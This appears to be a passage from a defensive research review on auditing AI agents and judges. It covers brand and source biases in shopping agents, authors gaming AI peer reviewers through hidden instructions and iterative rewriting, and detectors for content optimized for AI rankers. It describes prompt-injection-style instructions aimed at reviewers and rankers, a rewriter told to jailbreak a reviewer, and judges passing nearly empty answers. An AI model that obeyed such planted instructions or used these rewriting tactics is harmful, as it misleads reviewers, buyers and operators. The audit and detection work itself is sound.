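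Invented clinical evidence also worked, winning 73% of trials for an unknown brand. Chu and Hou estimate its value at 0.17 stars. When one invented brand used such claims, the real brand's share fell from 100% to 20%, but when all nine did, its share was 94%. Brands that made no such claims while others did received no recommendations. Chu and Hou treat this as a penalty for opting out, but those brands had also received none before any brand made the claims, so the experiment doesn't show that abstaining hurt them.

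Agents also favour some information sources over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attached different source names to equivalent content and asked models to choose. Many of their preferences made sense in context. For example, models picked papers labelled as from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health, but only 19% for computer vision. In a separate test with news articles, telling models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased the bias.

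*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on real search results for products, hotels and academic papers. Most agents preferred hotels listed on Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia, even after the researchers matched the items on position and the user's requirements. Relabelling an item with a preferred source made agents pick it more often in every model and subject area.

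### When responding to a cue is an error

A preference for a known brand or a popular product may be reasonable. An average rating based on 5,000 reviews is more reliable than one based on 12, and a buyer may be able to infer something about returns or repairs from a brand name. In Chu and Hou's identical listings, choosing the known brand left the imaginary buyer no worse off. The ACES price table can't show whether an agent gives reviews too much weight, because the prompt didn't include what the user wanted.

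The test is much clearer when the user states what they want. If a user asks for the cheapest kettle that holds 1.5 litres, an agent that picks a more expensive one because 10,000 people bought it has made a mistake. If the user asks for the most reliable kettle, that sales figure may deserve some weight. Agents do respond to such instructions. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to prioritize price on Amazon, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%.

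Song and colleagues' tests come closest to measuring errors on realistic requests. They compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer of the user's requirements, and counted only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a source it preferred and the better one came from a source it avoided. It chose the worse item 2% of the time when the sources were reversed, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference about either source.

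Even these results need some caution, because an AI judge decided which requirements each item met from only its title and a short extract, although it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. An agent might also use the source to guess what the extract left out. Song and colleagues found that supplying the missing information reduced the preference, as did a prompt that addressed the agent's assumptions about sources. An operator could therefore improve agents' decisions by giving them fuller listings.

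In some tests, one option is clearly best even if the user states no preference. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 picked a lower-rated one in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Agents that failed such tests sometimes dismissed the better price or rating as a display error. Position and flattering wording could then easily decide the choice, because the agent has already disregarded the only real difference.

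A change in what agents pick also doesn't show how much users lose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes this point about shopping studies in general. It describes experiments with 2,012 people in which conversational persuasion made them much more likely to choose sponsored e-books. But when they could keep the book or take a dollar, there was no significant drop in how much they valued their choice. An auditor should therefore report how often a cue led to a worse product separately from how often it changed the choice.

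### A short protocol

An auditor can test one cue on a shopping or tool-choosing agent as follows.

1. **State what the user wants.** Put it in the prompt, and include some lists with exactly one right answer.
2. **Hold the product constant.** Use pairs of listings with the same price, rating and specifications, and add the cue to each product equally often. These are counterfactual pairs with a rival on the page.
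3. **Randomize position.** *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that, across 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, the share of first-listed texts chosen ranged from 11% to 92%. An effect that large can hide any cue.
4. **Vary one cue.** Give the other listing a neutral sentence of similar length, since an agent may favour any added text.
5. **Raise the price of the product with the cue until its share falls to half.** Run the same price test without a cue, to check that the agent responds to price at all. For tools with no price, use a limit that matters to the task, such as file size.
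6. **Repeat after each model update.** Record the exact version, and keep the same listings so that the results are comparable.

As with search queries, adding product pairs is more useful than adding repetitions. Buecheler and colleagues used 1,152 trials per cue on only six pairs, and their estimates for the "10,000 customers" sentence ranged from 10% to more than 26%. Testing fifty pairs, each shown once in every combination of the four cue-and-position arrangements and eight price levels, would take 1,600 trials, about 40% more for about eight times as many pairs.

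## Testing AI reviewers and judges against rewritten submissions

In July 2025, an audit found 18 research preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, often in white or microscopic text. The instructions asked for a favourable assessment or particular comments. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 sources, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that authors had begun trying to manipulate AI review in public manuscripts.

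An AI reviewer is an AI judge that grades research papers. Authors are unusually well placed to game one, because they can upload a draft to a public model, read its criticisms, revise and ask again. They also have a reason to do so, since their reviewer may be an AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection company classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated.

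Hidden instructions are an easier problem than rewording. Software can compare the text in a file with the text visible on the page, and an author has no honest reason for the two to differ. Most conferences forbid the practice and reject such papers without review. Still, Wang and colleagues report that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable and that authors can also hide instructions in font encodings. Neither the software nor the rules would catch an author who rewords a paper to suit an AI reviewer, because every word is visible and better writing is allowed.

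### Changing only the abstract

The smallest such change is to the abstract. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 100 papers. ICLR had rejected 40, a conference for AI-generated research had rejected 40, and the journal Nature Communications had accepted 20.

The researchers compared three strategies for rewriting a paper's abstract. The meaning-preserving strategy reworded the abstract without adding, removing or strengthening anything. The rewriting strategy produced a new abstract from a summary of the paper, so it could choose what to stress. The overclaiming strategy made the contribution sound more important. Most tests ran for five rounds. In each round, a language model wrote four versions of the abstract, and an AI reviewer scored the whole paper six times with each version. The best version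 became the starting point for the next round. This took about five minutes and $1 for a ten-page paper.

The researchers then had the reviewer score the original and the final version eight times each. They counted a rewrite as a success only if the average score rose by a statistically significant amount. On the 80 rejected papers, the best of the three strategies succeeded about 38% of the time. The successful papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini.

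Those averages leave out the papers where rewording failed. If those papers' scores stayed the same on average, the gain across all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. Because the test counts the best of three strategies, up to 15% of papers could pass at a 5% significance level even if rewording had no effect. The 38% that passed is well above that, but probably includes some false positives.

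The evidence on published papers is much weaker. On the 20 journal papers, the rewriting strategy succeeded four times with Gemini and once with GPT. One success in 20 is what a test at the 5% significance level would produce by chance. The abstract also makes up a smaller share of these longer papers, about 1.5% of the text compared with 3.5% for the conference papers.

### Rewriting the whole paper around the same evidence

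In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let a rewriting agent change much more. They collected over 500 unpublished preprints and divided each into three zones. The agent could not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. It could rephrase the methods and analysis as long as the facts stayed the same. It could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, but could not add unsupported claims.

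The agent worked in up to eight rounds. In each, it read three AI reviews of the current version, chose from more than 20 editing strategies, revised the paper and obtained three new reviews. It kept the revision only if the reviews had improved. A paper counted as a success if its average score rose by at least one point out of ten.

| AI reviewer | Average score before | Average score after | Success rate |
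|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Across the three reviewers, the success rate averaged 75.1% and the gain averaged 1.21 points. On the ICLR scale, a 6 is just above the acceptance threshold, so the typical paper moved from a rejection to borderline. Scores for papers with concrete gaps, such as experiments on a single dataset, levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5.

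Luck cannot explain much of this. An agent that keeps the highest-scoring of eight versions will tend to keep one that happened to get generous reviews, but the AI reviewers were consistent. Even for the most variable of the three, picking the luckiest of eight equally good versions would add only about 0.2 points.

The gains were smaller when a different model reviewed the finished papers. On a subset, the average gain was 1.42 points with the reviewer that the agent had practised on and 0.88 with another. Papers tuned to GPT-5 mini gained 0.13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An author who doesn't know which model a conference uses can therefore usually expect some gain, but a smaller one.

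A single rewrite also achieves less than repeated attempts. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model an ICLR 2026 paper and an AI review of it and asked for one rewrite, which cost about $0.25. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. However, one of the four prompts told the rewriter to jailbreak the reviewer, and some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The average therefore includes some rewrites with false evidence and perhaps some with direct instructions to the reviewer, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the effect of rewriting papers without changing their scientific content.

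Yang and colleagues ran their own version of this single rewrite on some of their papers, so it can be compared directly with their full procedure. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, one rewrite added 0.33 points and the full procedure added 1.53. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were 0.25 and 1.02.

### What has to stay fixed

To show that a rewrite exploited a reviewer, a tester has to rule out that the paper itself improved. Keeping the tables and equations unchanged is a good start, but a paper's substance also includes the conclusions drawn from them and its stated weaknesses.

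Yang and colleagues had three human annotators check this by comparing 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original. Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the researchers' threshold for having the same scientific content. The experimental setup was almost always preserved, scoring 1.93 out of 2, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97.

The audit didn't record whether those claims became stronger or weaker, which affects whether the higher scores were deserved. If the new version claimed more on the same evidence, its higher score was even less deserved than the researchers suggest. But one of the agent's strategies was to scale back claims that were too strong, which makes a paper more accurate and deserves some credit. Another was to delete direct admissions that the experiments were insufficient, which is hard to call a change of presentation because it withholds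 information from the reader.

The edits within a single paper can be mixed. In one example, an AI reviewer gave a paper on measuring data visualizations 3 out of 10 and listed six weaknesses. After the rewrite, it gave the paper a 6.

- The reviewer had complained that there were only two datasets. The agent called them "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer repeated that phrase as a strength, though it still mentioned the narrow scope. This is presentation-only exploitation.
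- The reviewer had complained that a comparison was missing. The agent added a paragraph explaining why the comparison was impractical, and the complaint became milder. The authors had never made such a decision, so the explanation was invented after the fact.
- The reviewer had complained that there was no analysis of computing costs. The agent added one to the discussion, and the complaint disappeared. If the analysis was correct, this was an honest improvement.

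An auditor who looked only at the rise from 3 to 6 would count all three as the same fault.

### Does clearer writing deserve the points?

An author accused of gaming an AI reviewer can reply that the new version is easier to read, and that readability is part of what reviewers should reward. This defense has some merit. Wang and colleagues cite APRES, a revision system that optimizes a paper's presentation without changing its core content, and experts often preferred its versions. In Li and colleagues' study of abstracts, the most successful strategy was the one whose prompt explicitly asked for better clarity, coherence and precision.

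But clearer writing doesn't seem to account for most of the gains. In the same study, scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, even though a new abstract doesn't change the experiments. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the agent kept 49% of revisions that repositioned the paper against earlier work, compared with 28% of those that polished the prose and 31% of revisions overall.

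The best evidence comes from *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), which changed one feature at a time. The study used 120 ICLR submissions, spread evenly over six levels of human score. Two language models rewrote each paper, strengthening each of six features in one version and weakening it in another. Five AI reviewers then scored all the versions. The table gives the average change in score from the original, in points out of ten.

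| Feature | Pushed up | Pushed down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Confidence about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formal, technical wording | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

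The features closest to readability, in the bottom three rows, made little difference. The top three rows concern how strongly an author argues for the paper. For confidence and breadth, most of the gap comes from penalties for more cautious claims. An author who limits a claim to the settings tested loses about 0.3 points, which gives authors a reason to be less careful.

The rewriters had instructions to preserve each paper's meaning, and software checked that citations, equations and code were intact, but the researchers deliberately allowed changes to captions, tables and the interpretation of results. Some versions may therefore have claimed more or less than the evidence supported. Other changes may have helped readers, for example by making a real comparison easier to find.

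Under a stricter prompt, reviewers had to give concrete evidence for high ratings and were told not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently make scores less sensitive to rewriting. Similarly, the shopping agents described earlier kept their position biases when told to ignore position.

Comparing two opposite rewrites also controls for regression to the mean. A paper that happens to get a harsh review will tend to score higher the next time, even if nobody has rewritten it. Li and colleagues, who mostly used one review per version, found that papers with low initial AI scores tended to rise and papers with high ones tended to fall. The upward and downward versions share the same original, so this effect cancels out when their scores are compared. It can still distort a simple before-and-after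 comparison, especially if the tester chose papers that the AI reviewer had scored badly.

The study also puts the 75.1% success rate in context. Raising all six features at once added 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. A second pass worked no better when the rewriter had first seen an AI review. The much larger gains of Yang and colleagues probably depend on discarding failed revisions, about two-thirds of the total. Authors who can query a reviewer many times are therefore a bigger concern than those who ask for advice once.

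### Asking people about the same pairs

These comparisons don't show how many points the rewrites deserved. Yang and colleagues asked people whether the content had changed, not which version was better, and the abstract study assumed that each paper's merit stayed the same. To measure how many points were deserved, an auditor needs qualified people to score the same counterfactual pairs.

Measuring how much rewriting raises human scores takes many people. Someone who has read the original will recognize the rewrite, so different people must score each version. If different people's scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then with 60 papers and one person per version, the estimated average gain is uncertain by about 0.5 points either way. With three people per version, the uncertainty falls to about 0.3 points.

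The auditor can also separate clarity from overclaiming by giving readers a short quiz about the paper. It could include questions about how many datasets the authors used, whether they tested the method outside the laboratory, and which result was weakest. A clearer version should produce more correct answers, while one that overclaims will lead more readers to believe that the authors showed something they did not.

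### Criticism drawn from the appendix

AI reviewers also draw more of their criticisms from appendices than human reviewers do. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, November 2026) traced each weakness listed in a review to the section it concerned. For 200 submissions to ICLR 2027, four recent GPT and Claude models drew 62% of their criticisms at least partly from the appendices. The figure was 8.4% in human reviews of submissions to the 2021 to 2024 conferences. About 48% of the AI criticisms combined appendix material with the main text, and 14% concerned the appendix alone.

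The two groups contained different papers, and the AI-reviewed ones had longer appendices, at least 15 pages compared with 10. That probably explains only part of the large gap, because on the same set of papers, the older GPT-5 drew less than 30% of its criticisms from appendices, while newer GPT models drew 60% to 70%. An upgrade that makes a model better at reading can therefore introduce this kind of weakness.

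This is a bias but not yet an exploit. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure scores or check whether the criticisms were valid, and a reviewer should still point out real errors in an appendix. But authors might get higher scores by leaving out supporting detail. An operator can test this by submitting the same paper with its full appendix and with a shortened one. If the shorter version scores higher, the reviewer is penalizing authors for disclosing more.

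### Broken arguments and empty answers

An automated reviewer that gives too much weight to framing may also overlook problems of substance. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 versions, the edit broke a step the paper's argument depended on. In the other 540, the argument remained sound. The automated reviewers' scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Reducing the credit such a reviewer gives for confident framing would not be enough, because the reviewer would still miss the broken argument.

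Even less content can fool AI judges of other kinds of work. A 2026 survey of AI judge security reports that these judges can wrongly pass an answer containing little more than the opening of a solution. This is probably because careful solutions often begin in recognizable ways, so the opening works as a cue even when nothing follows it. Similarly, a robin will attack a bare tuft of red feathers. The fault is easy to test for because no judge should pass an empty answer. It is especially serious when a developer uses the judge's verdicts to train another model, which will try the shortcut far more often than any student or job applicant would.

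### A protocol for submitted work

The following test suits anyone who uses an AI judge on essays, grant proposals, job applications or papers.

1. **Choose about 60 past submissions by their human marks.** Choosing the ones that the AI judge marked lowest would make almost any rewrite look effective.
2. **List what must not change.** For each submission, write down the evidence, the main claims and the admitted weaknesses. Someone who doesn't know the scores should check every new version against the list. A deleted weakness counts as a change of substance.
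3. **Prepare five versions of each.** These are the original, a neutral rewrite, a clearer version with claims of the same strength, a version with bolder claims in otherwise similar prose, and a damaged version in which a key step or result no longer supports the conclusion. Add a few blank and nearly blank submissions to the batch.
4. **Score every version at least three times, in separate sessions.** Use the exact model, prompt and file format that real submissions go through. A judge that reads a PDF may respond differently to the same text pasted into a prompt.
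5. **Let a rewriter practise.** Give it the judge's comments and scores for eight rounds, with the evidence frozen, and keep the best version. Then discard the scores from the practice rounds and obtain new ones, both from the same judge and from a judge built on another company's model.
6. **Have people score the same versions.** They should not know which is which, and nobody should see two versions of the same submission.

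The main result is the gain in the judge's scores over the neutral rewrite, minus the same gain in human scores. It should be reported separately for the clearer, bolder and practised versions. If the judge's gains vary between submissions with a standard deviation of one point, 60 submissions are enough to estimate its average gain to within about 0.25 points. Subtracting the human gain makes the main result less precise than that.

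The operator should also count how many versions cross the pass mark, because an average gain does not show how many decisions would change. A rise of 0.5 points makes no difference to a submission that was going to fail by three. The operator should count passes among the damaged versions separately. If the judge passes most of them, its scores are a poor measure of substance, even if rewriting barely changes those scores.

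## Detecting optimized content

When a suspicious page turns up in a scorer's results, the operator needs to know whether someone optimized the text for an AI system, whether it misleads readers, and whether it changed the result. The answers can differ. For example, a copywriter might restructure an accurate page about a kettle for an AI system without moving it from eighth place. A rival's page might reach first place because it describes an invented laboratory test, in clumsy prose that no style detector would flag.

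| Question | Signal | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone optimize the text? | A text classifier, a search for hidden text, or the posting pattern of the accounts behind it | Whether the content is true and whether the optimization worked |
| Does it mislead? | A check of its claims and sources | Accurate pages that win on tone |
| Did it change a result? | A second score for a neutral rewrite | Whether the author meant to influence the scorer |

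### Telling optimization from AI writing

*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, August 2026) tested text classifiers on 3,200 texts. For each of 400 queries about health, finance, technology and travel, the researchers found one page from before October 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. A language model polished the wording of each page, and a model also wrote a new article from a summary of the page. The original, polished and new versions gave 1,200 unoptimized texts.

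They then made 2,000 optimized texts by applying eight families of optimizer to the human-written and AI-written versions. The families included AutoGEO and the older writing tactics, "stealthy" variants of both that avoided obvious signs of optimization, and praise or instructions aimed at the ranker. In one family, people optimized the texts by hand.

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, did well on this test without any training for it. Its F1 was 0.876, close to the best existing method's 0.880. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most optimized texts and most of its flags are correct. But the detailed results imply that Pangram flagged about 81% of the unoptimized AI-written texts, compared with 4% of the texts that people had originally written, so it was mostly detecting AI writing rather than optimization.

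That worked on the benchmark because language models wrote 1,750 of the 2,000 optimized texts. A classifier trained on such data can learn the same shortcut, since most of the texts labeled as optimized have an AI style. It can then give that style too much weight, just as rankers overweight other features. The shortcut also misses texts that people optimized. When asked directly whether a text was optimized, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 99% of the texts with praise or instructions aimed at the ranker, but only 4% and 7% of those optimized by hand.

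### Training on pairs

Chu and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by training a detector on pairs of texts. Let z be the detector's score for a text, where z above 0 means "optimized". Training minimizes

classification error + average of max(0, 2 − (z_optimized − z_original)) + average of |z_polished − z_original|

The second term penalizes the detector unless optimizing a text raises its score by at least 2. The third penalizes any change in score after ordinary AI polishing. Suppose a page scores −1, its optimized version 0.5 and its polished version 0.2. The optimized version scores only 1.5 higher than the original, so the second term adds a penalty of 0.5. The polished version scores 1.2 higher, so the third term adds a penalty of 1.2. A detector that only recognizes AI editing can't avoid both penalties, because a language model has usually edited both versions. After training,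 the detector can score a text without seeing its other versions.

Paired training raised the F1 score of ModernBERT, a small open language model, from 0.862 to 0.944. The researchers also divided the test texts into four groups by whether they were optimized and whether a person or an AI had written the original. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 0.725 to 0.883, and the gap in false-positive rates between AI-written and human-written originals fell from 0.263 to 0.108.

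The remaining gap still matters. At the decision threshold of 0.5, the published scores imply that the detector caught 552 of 602 optimized texts (91.7%) and wrongly flagged 16 of 360 others (4.4%). Of those 16, 14 were among the 120 AI-written texts and 2 were among the 240 that people had originally written, so an honest AI-written text was about 14 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Halving the weight on the polishing pairs reduced the gap to 0.025 but also lowered F1 to 0.931, a trade that many operators would probably accept.

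### What a flagged share of 8.9% means

Chu and colleagues ran the detector on live pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 898 of 10,095 pages, or 8.90%, which they report as an estimate of how common GEO is. They acknowledge that the detector makes errors but do not correct the estimate for those errors.

A standard correction, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, starts from the fact that flagged pages include both optimized pages that the detector caught and ordinary pages that it flagged by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. Solving for the true share gives

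true prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Where the rates come from | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | Illustration | 4.3% |
| 95% | 8% | Illustration | 1.0% |
| 91.7% | 4.4% | Main test, one-third of controls AI-written | 5.1% |
| 89.0% | 1.1% | Second test, all controls from before October 2022 | 8.9% |

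The last row reproduces the published figure, but its controls contain no modern AI-written pages. The third row is probably closer to the live web, but its false-positive rate is based on only 16 mistakes. Given sampling error alone, that rate could be from about 2.7% to 7.1%, which would lower the corrected prevalence from about 7% to 2% as the rate rises.

A larger uncertainty is that the detector's error rates may differ between live pages and the benchmark. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a detector of AI writing to wrongly flag 1% of human benchmark text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, which almost certainly contained very little AI writing. If GEO-Flag's false-positive rate doubled to 8.9% on live pages, the corrected prevalence would be zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)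 warns that the correction becomes unstable when the detection and false-positive rates are close together. The correction also gives a negative prevalence if the flagged share falls below the false-positive rate, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such values with zero.

The detector may make more mistakes on commercial pages. The unoptimized benchmark texts all come from 14 established sites, including Wikipedia, the BBC and Nature. On the live web, the detector flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages but 11 of 54 Amazon pages. One of the Amazon pages sells a prepaid phone plan and repeats its price, data allowance and roaming terms in short statements. Sellers ordinarily write listings this way, though Chu and colleagues present it as a strong sign of GEO.

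Following Visokay and colleagues' approach, an operator can estimate its detector's false-positive rate by running it on pages archived before 2022 from the kinds of site it screens. The test set should also include unoptimized AI-written pages, since the archived pages contain almost none. Product listings, forum posts and news articles each need a separate rate and correction.

### Whether AI writing explains the rise

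Among pages that declare when they were last modified, the flagged share rose from 2.4% for 2023 to 7.0% for 2024, 12.8% for 2025 and 16.36% for 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI-written or AI-edited text also rose, from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026, and to 32.8% among English-only pages. The share is probably higher among new pages. *SlopShape* (2026) cites an industry estimate that roughly half of newly published English articles are mainly AI-written.

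At the benchmark error rates, every 10-point rise in the share of AI-written pages adds about 1.1 points of false flags. If that share rose from 10% to 50% among recently modified pages, false flags would explain about 4 points of the 14-point rise in the flagged share. Even a complete switch from human to AI writing would explain only 11. AI writing therefore probably accounts for part of the increase but not all of it, unless the detector does much worse on live AI-written pages than on the benchmark.

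The dates are also weak evidence, because only a fifth of the pages include one and a modification date doesn't show when anyone optimized the text. Publishers that optimize may also update their pages more often, which would push optimized pages into the latest year. The final increase, from 12.8% to 16.36%, is small enough to be due to chance.

The same problem affects comparisons between search systems. Averaged by query, the share of pages the detector flagged was 1.43 percentage points higher for Gemini than for Google Search. False flags alone could produce this difference if 13% more of Gemini's pages were AI-written, but they would largely cancel out if the false-positive rate were the same for both systems.

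### Checking the citations

Chu and colleagues checked the links cited in flagged pages to find out whether the pages relied on good sources. A language model assigned each linked site to one of three tiers: official or peer-reviewed sources, professionally edited or curated ones, and sites with little editorial accountability, such as forums, promotional pages and anonymous blogs. A program then tried to open each link, and fixed rules combined the tier and the outcome into a rating of high, medium or low verifiability.

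Of 6,663 citations on flagged pages, 69.34% were rated low. The audit did not cover unflagged pages, so the ordinary rate is unknown. A travel article that links to hotels' own promotional pages would score poorly whether or not it was optimized. Nearly all the low ratings were based on the type of site, and only 33 went to better sources whose links didn't work. The overall percentage also gives more weight to pages with many links, and 409 of the 898 flagged pages had no citations. The share rated low was 46% on Google's flagged pages and 74% on Gemini's.

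The rating also doesn't show whether a claim is true or whether the linked page supports it. To judge whether a page misleads, someone has to pick the claims that would affect a reader's decision, open the sources, and check whether those sources support the claims and are independent of the seller.

### Finding accounts that work together

Independence is hard to judge from a single article. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a claim that one bicycle brand is the "king" of a traditional hierarchy of road-bike makers. Baidu's assistant repeated the claim and cited pages that did make it. A check of whether the citations supported the answer would have found nothing wrong, but accounts in a paid-content network had published 1,185 articles naming the brand.

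The researchers found the network by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor. They looked up the accounts that published them, collected the names of other clients those accounts promoted, and searched for more accounts promoting the same clients. An account that was still active in 2025 or later counted as part of the network if it showed at least one of these signs:

- it posted for several clients
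- it shared titles with another account promoting the same client
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts doing so.

This produced 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms. When one person labelled a sample of accounts without seeing the signals, the rule's precision and recall were both 92.3%. The sample contained only 72 accounts with a clear label, all from one platform, so the true precision could be as low as 83%. Genuine news outlets that carry sponsored articles can also match the rule, and the researchers had to exclude 51 of them.

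Posting patterns are a more durable signal than wording. After the television programme about the fictitious wristband, the share of the network's articles on its main platform that had ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. In early September, the bicycle campaign switched within days to other formats, mainly "corrections" that called rankings misleading and then described what was supposedly the brand's real standing. A classifier trained on rankings could easily have missed these articles, but they came from accounts that were already posting for the brand. Tang and colleagues can't establish whether the network was avoiding detection or its clients wanted something different.

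Finding a campaign also doesn't prove that it worked. Across 14 clients with sustained campaigns, AI assistants named the client in 52% of answers, but clients with more articles were not named more often. The articles may still have had an effect, since vendors may publish most in the categories where mentions are hardest to get.

### Hidden text and fluent persuasion

A classifier that receives only a page's extracted text can't tell which parts a reader could see. Comparing the extracted text with the visible page is less conclusive for web pages than for submitted papers, because legitimate web pages also contain invisible text, such as collapsed menus and screen-reader labels. The useful signs of manipulation are sentences addressed to an AI system and claims that appear nowhere on the visible page.

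Instructions can be hard to catch even when they are visible. Before paired training, Chu and colleagues' ModernBERT classifier caught only 5 of 24 articles that had been changed only by adding an instruction to the ranker before and after the text. Most of each article was ordinary prose, so a search for instructions should examine short passages separately.

Strings of odd words are easier to find because they raise a text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model. In the 2026 GEO-Bench, strings computed from a ranker's internals multiplied the perplexity of descriptions by 1.6 to 9. But Nimase and colleagues found that all the strongest persuasive methods lowered it. Jin and colleagues similarly report that a perplexity filter removed nearly all of CORE's strings but left most of its imitation reviews.

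*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI judge to look for persuasion. The judge scores each listing on appeals to authority, popularity and urgency, on attacks on rivals, and on step-by-step arguments that end in a recommendation. It detected 89.6% of CORE's arguments and 96.2% of CORE's reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. Among simpler rewrites, it caught 70% of those with invented quotations, but only 13% of those with invented citations, 3% of those with added statistics and 2% of those with a more authoritative tone. The change in tone, which comes closest to exploiting presentation alone, was flagged about as often as honest text.

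### Rescoring a neutral rewrite

When an authoritative tone leaves little trace, the operator can measure its effect by removing it. An AI editor rewrites the suspicious page in plain language, and the operator runs the scorer again with the rewrite in place of the original and compares the scores.

A page's drop in rank after a rewrite needs to be compared with the average drop for similar pages, because rewriting changes ordinary pages too. If a page falls from second place to sixth while comparable pages fall by one place on average, its original wording accounts for about three places, though human judges may find that the original deserved some of them.

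Other kinds of exploitation require different changes to the content. The operator removes only the disputed claim if it suspects false evidence, the hidden text if it suspects a hidden instruction, and all but one copy of the article if it suspects a coordinated campaign. If the result stays the same over repeated runs, the manipulation probably didn't cause it.

Yu and colleagues tested neutral rewriting as a defence, paraphrasing every listing before ranking. This pushed the manipulated listing back out of the top three in 98 of 105 successful CORE attacks. It also pushed out 4.0% of the honest listings they checked, compared with 0.6% for their persuasion judge. Rewriting every listing at once does not identify which one was manipulated, whereas rewriting one suspect listing at a time tests each separately.

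How well the method works also depends on whether the operator wants better writing to raise a listing's rank. In another test, 44 listings reached the top three after edits for fluency, vocabulary or simpler language. Yu and colleagues regard such edits as legitimate, but paraphrasing pushed 30 of the listings back out. An operator who wants to reward clarity would count those 30 demotions as errors, but one who wants rankings to depend only on product facts might not.

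### How optimizers adapt

Optimizers can change their text once they learn what a detector looks for. *E-GEO* (2025) describes adding a line to a shopping ranker's prompt telling it to mark down manipulative descriptions and list questionable products. An automated optimizer's instructions for rewriting listings then shifted towards careful prose, with phrases such as "neutral and trustworthy tone". The resulting listings may be less pushy, but they can still contain false claims.

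Some optimized text escapes detection without being designed to. In GEO-Bench, the judge flagged 60% of TAP's texts when Llama wrote them but only 22% when Qwen did, although both sets gained almost the same number of places in the ranking. Neither model had access to the judge. For three kinds of rewrite, including the authoritative one, over 90% of the products that the edits moved to first place passed the filter. A detector's overall catch rate can therefore be misleading, because the texts it catches may be the ones that had little effect on rankings.

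Adapting an attack to evade detection can still make it less effective. CORE's texts are so long that a simple length limit detected most of them. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, the length check did no better than chance, but the attacks reached the top three in only 17.5% to 19% of cases, down from 51%.

Access to the detector makes evasion much easier. If each version of a page had an independent 8.3% chance of escaping GEO-Flag, a seller who tried thirty versions would have a 93% chance of finding at least one that passed. Versions of the same page are not independent, so the seller's chance is probably lower. An operator can lower that chance further by keeping detector scores private and limiting how often a seller can resubmit.

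### The cost to honest writers

Most pages are not optimized, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can wrongly flag many of them. Suppose 5% of 10,000 pages are optimized. At GEO-Flag's benchmark rates, the detector would flag about 458 of those 500 pages and about 422 of the other 9,500, so nearly half its flags would be wrong. Even at Yu and colleagues' lower false-positive rate of 1.2%, a marketplace with a million honest listings would wrongly flag about 12,000 of them.

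A detector's false positive rate can also jump when it moves to a new catalogue. Nimase and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 5% of original descriptions on four datasets, but the same threshold flagged 43% on a fifth. An operator that automatically demoted flagged listings there would have penalized many sellers who had not optimized their descriptions.

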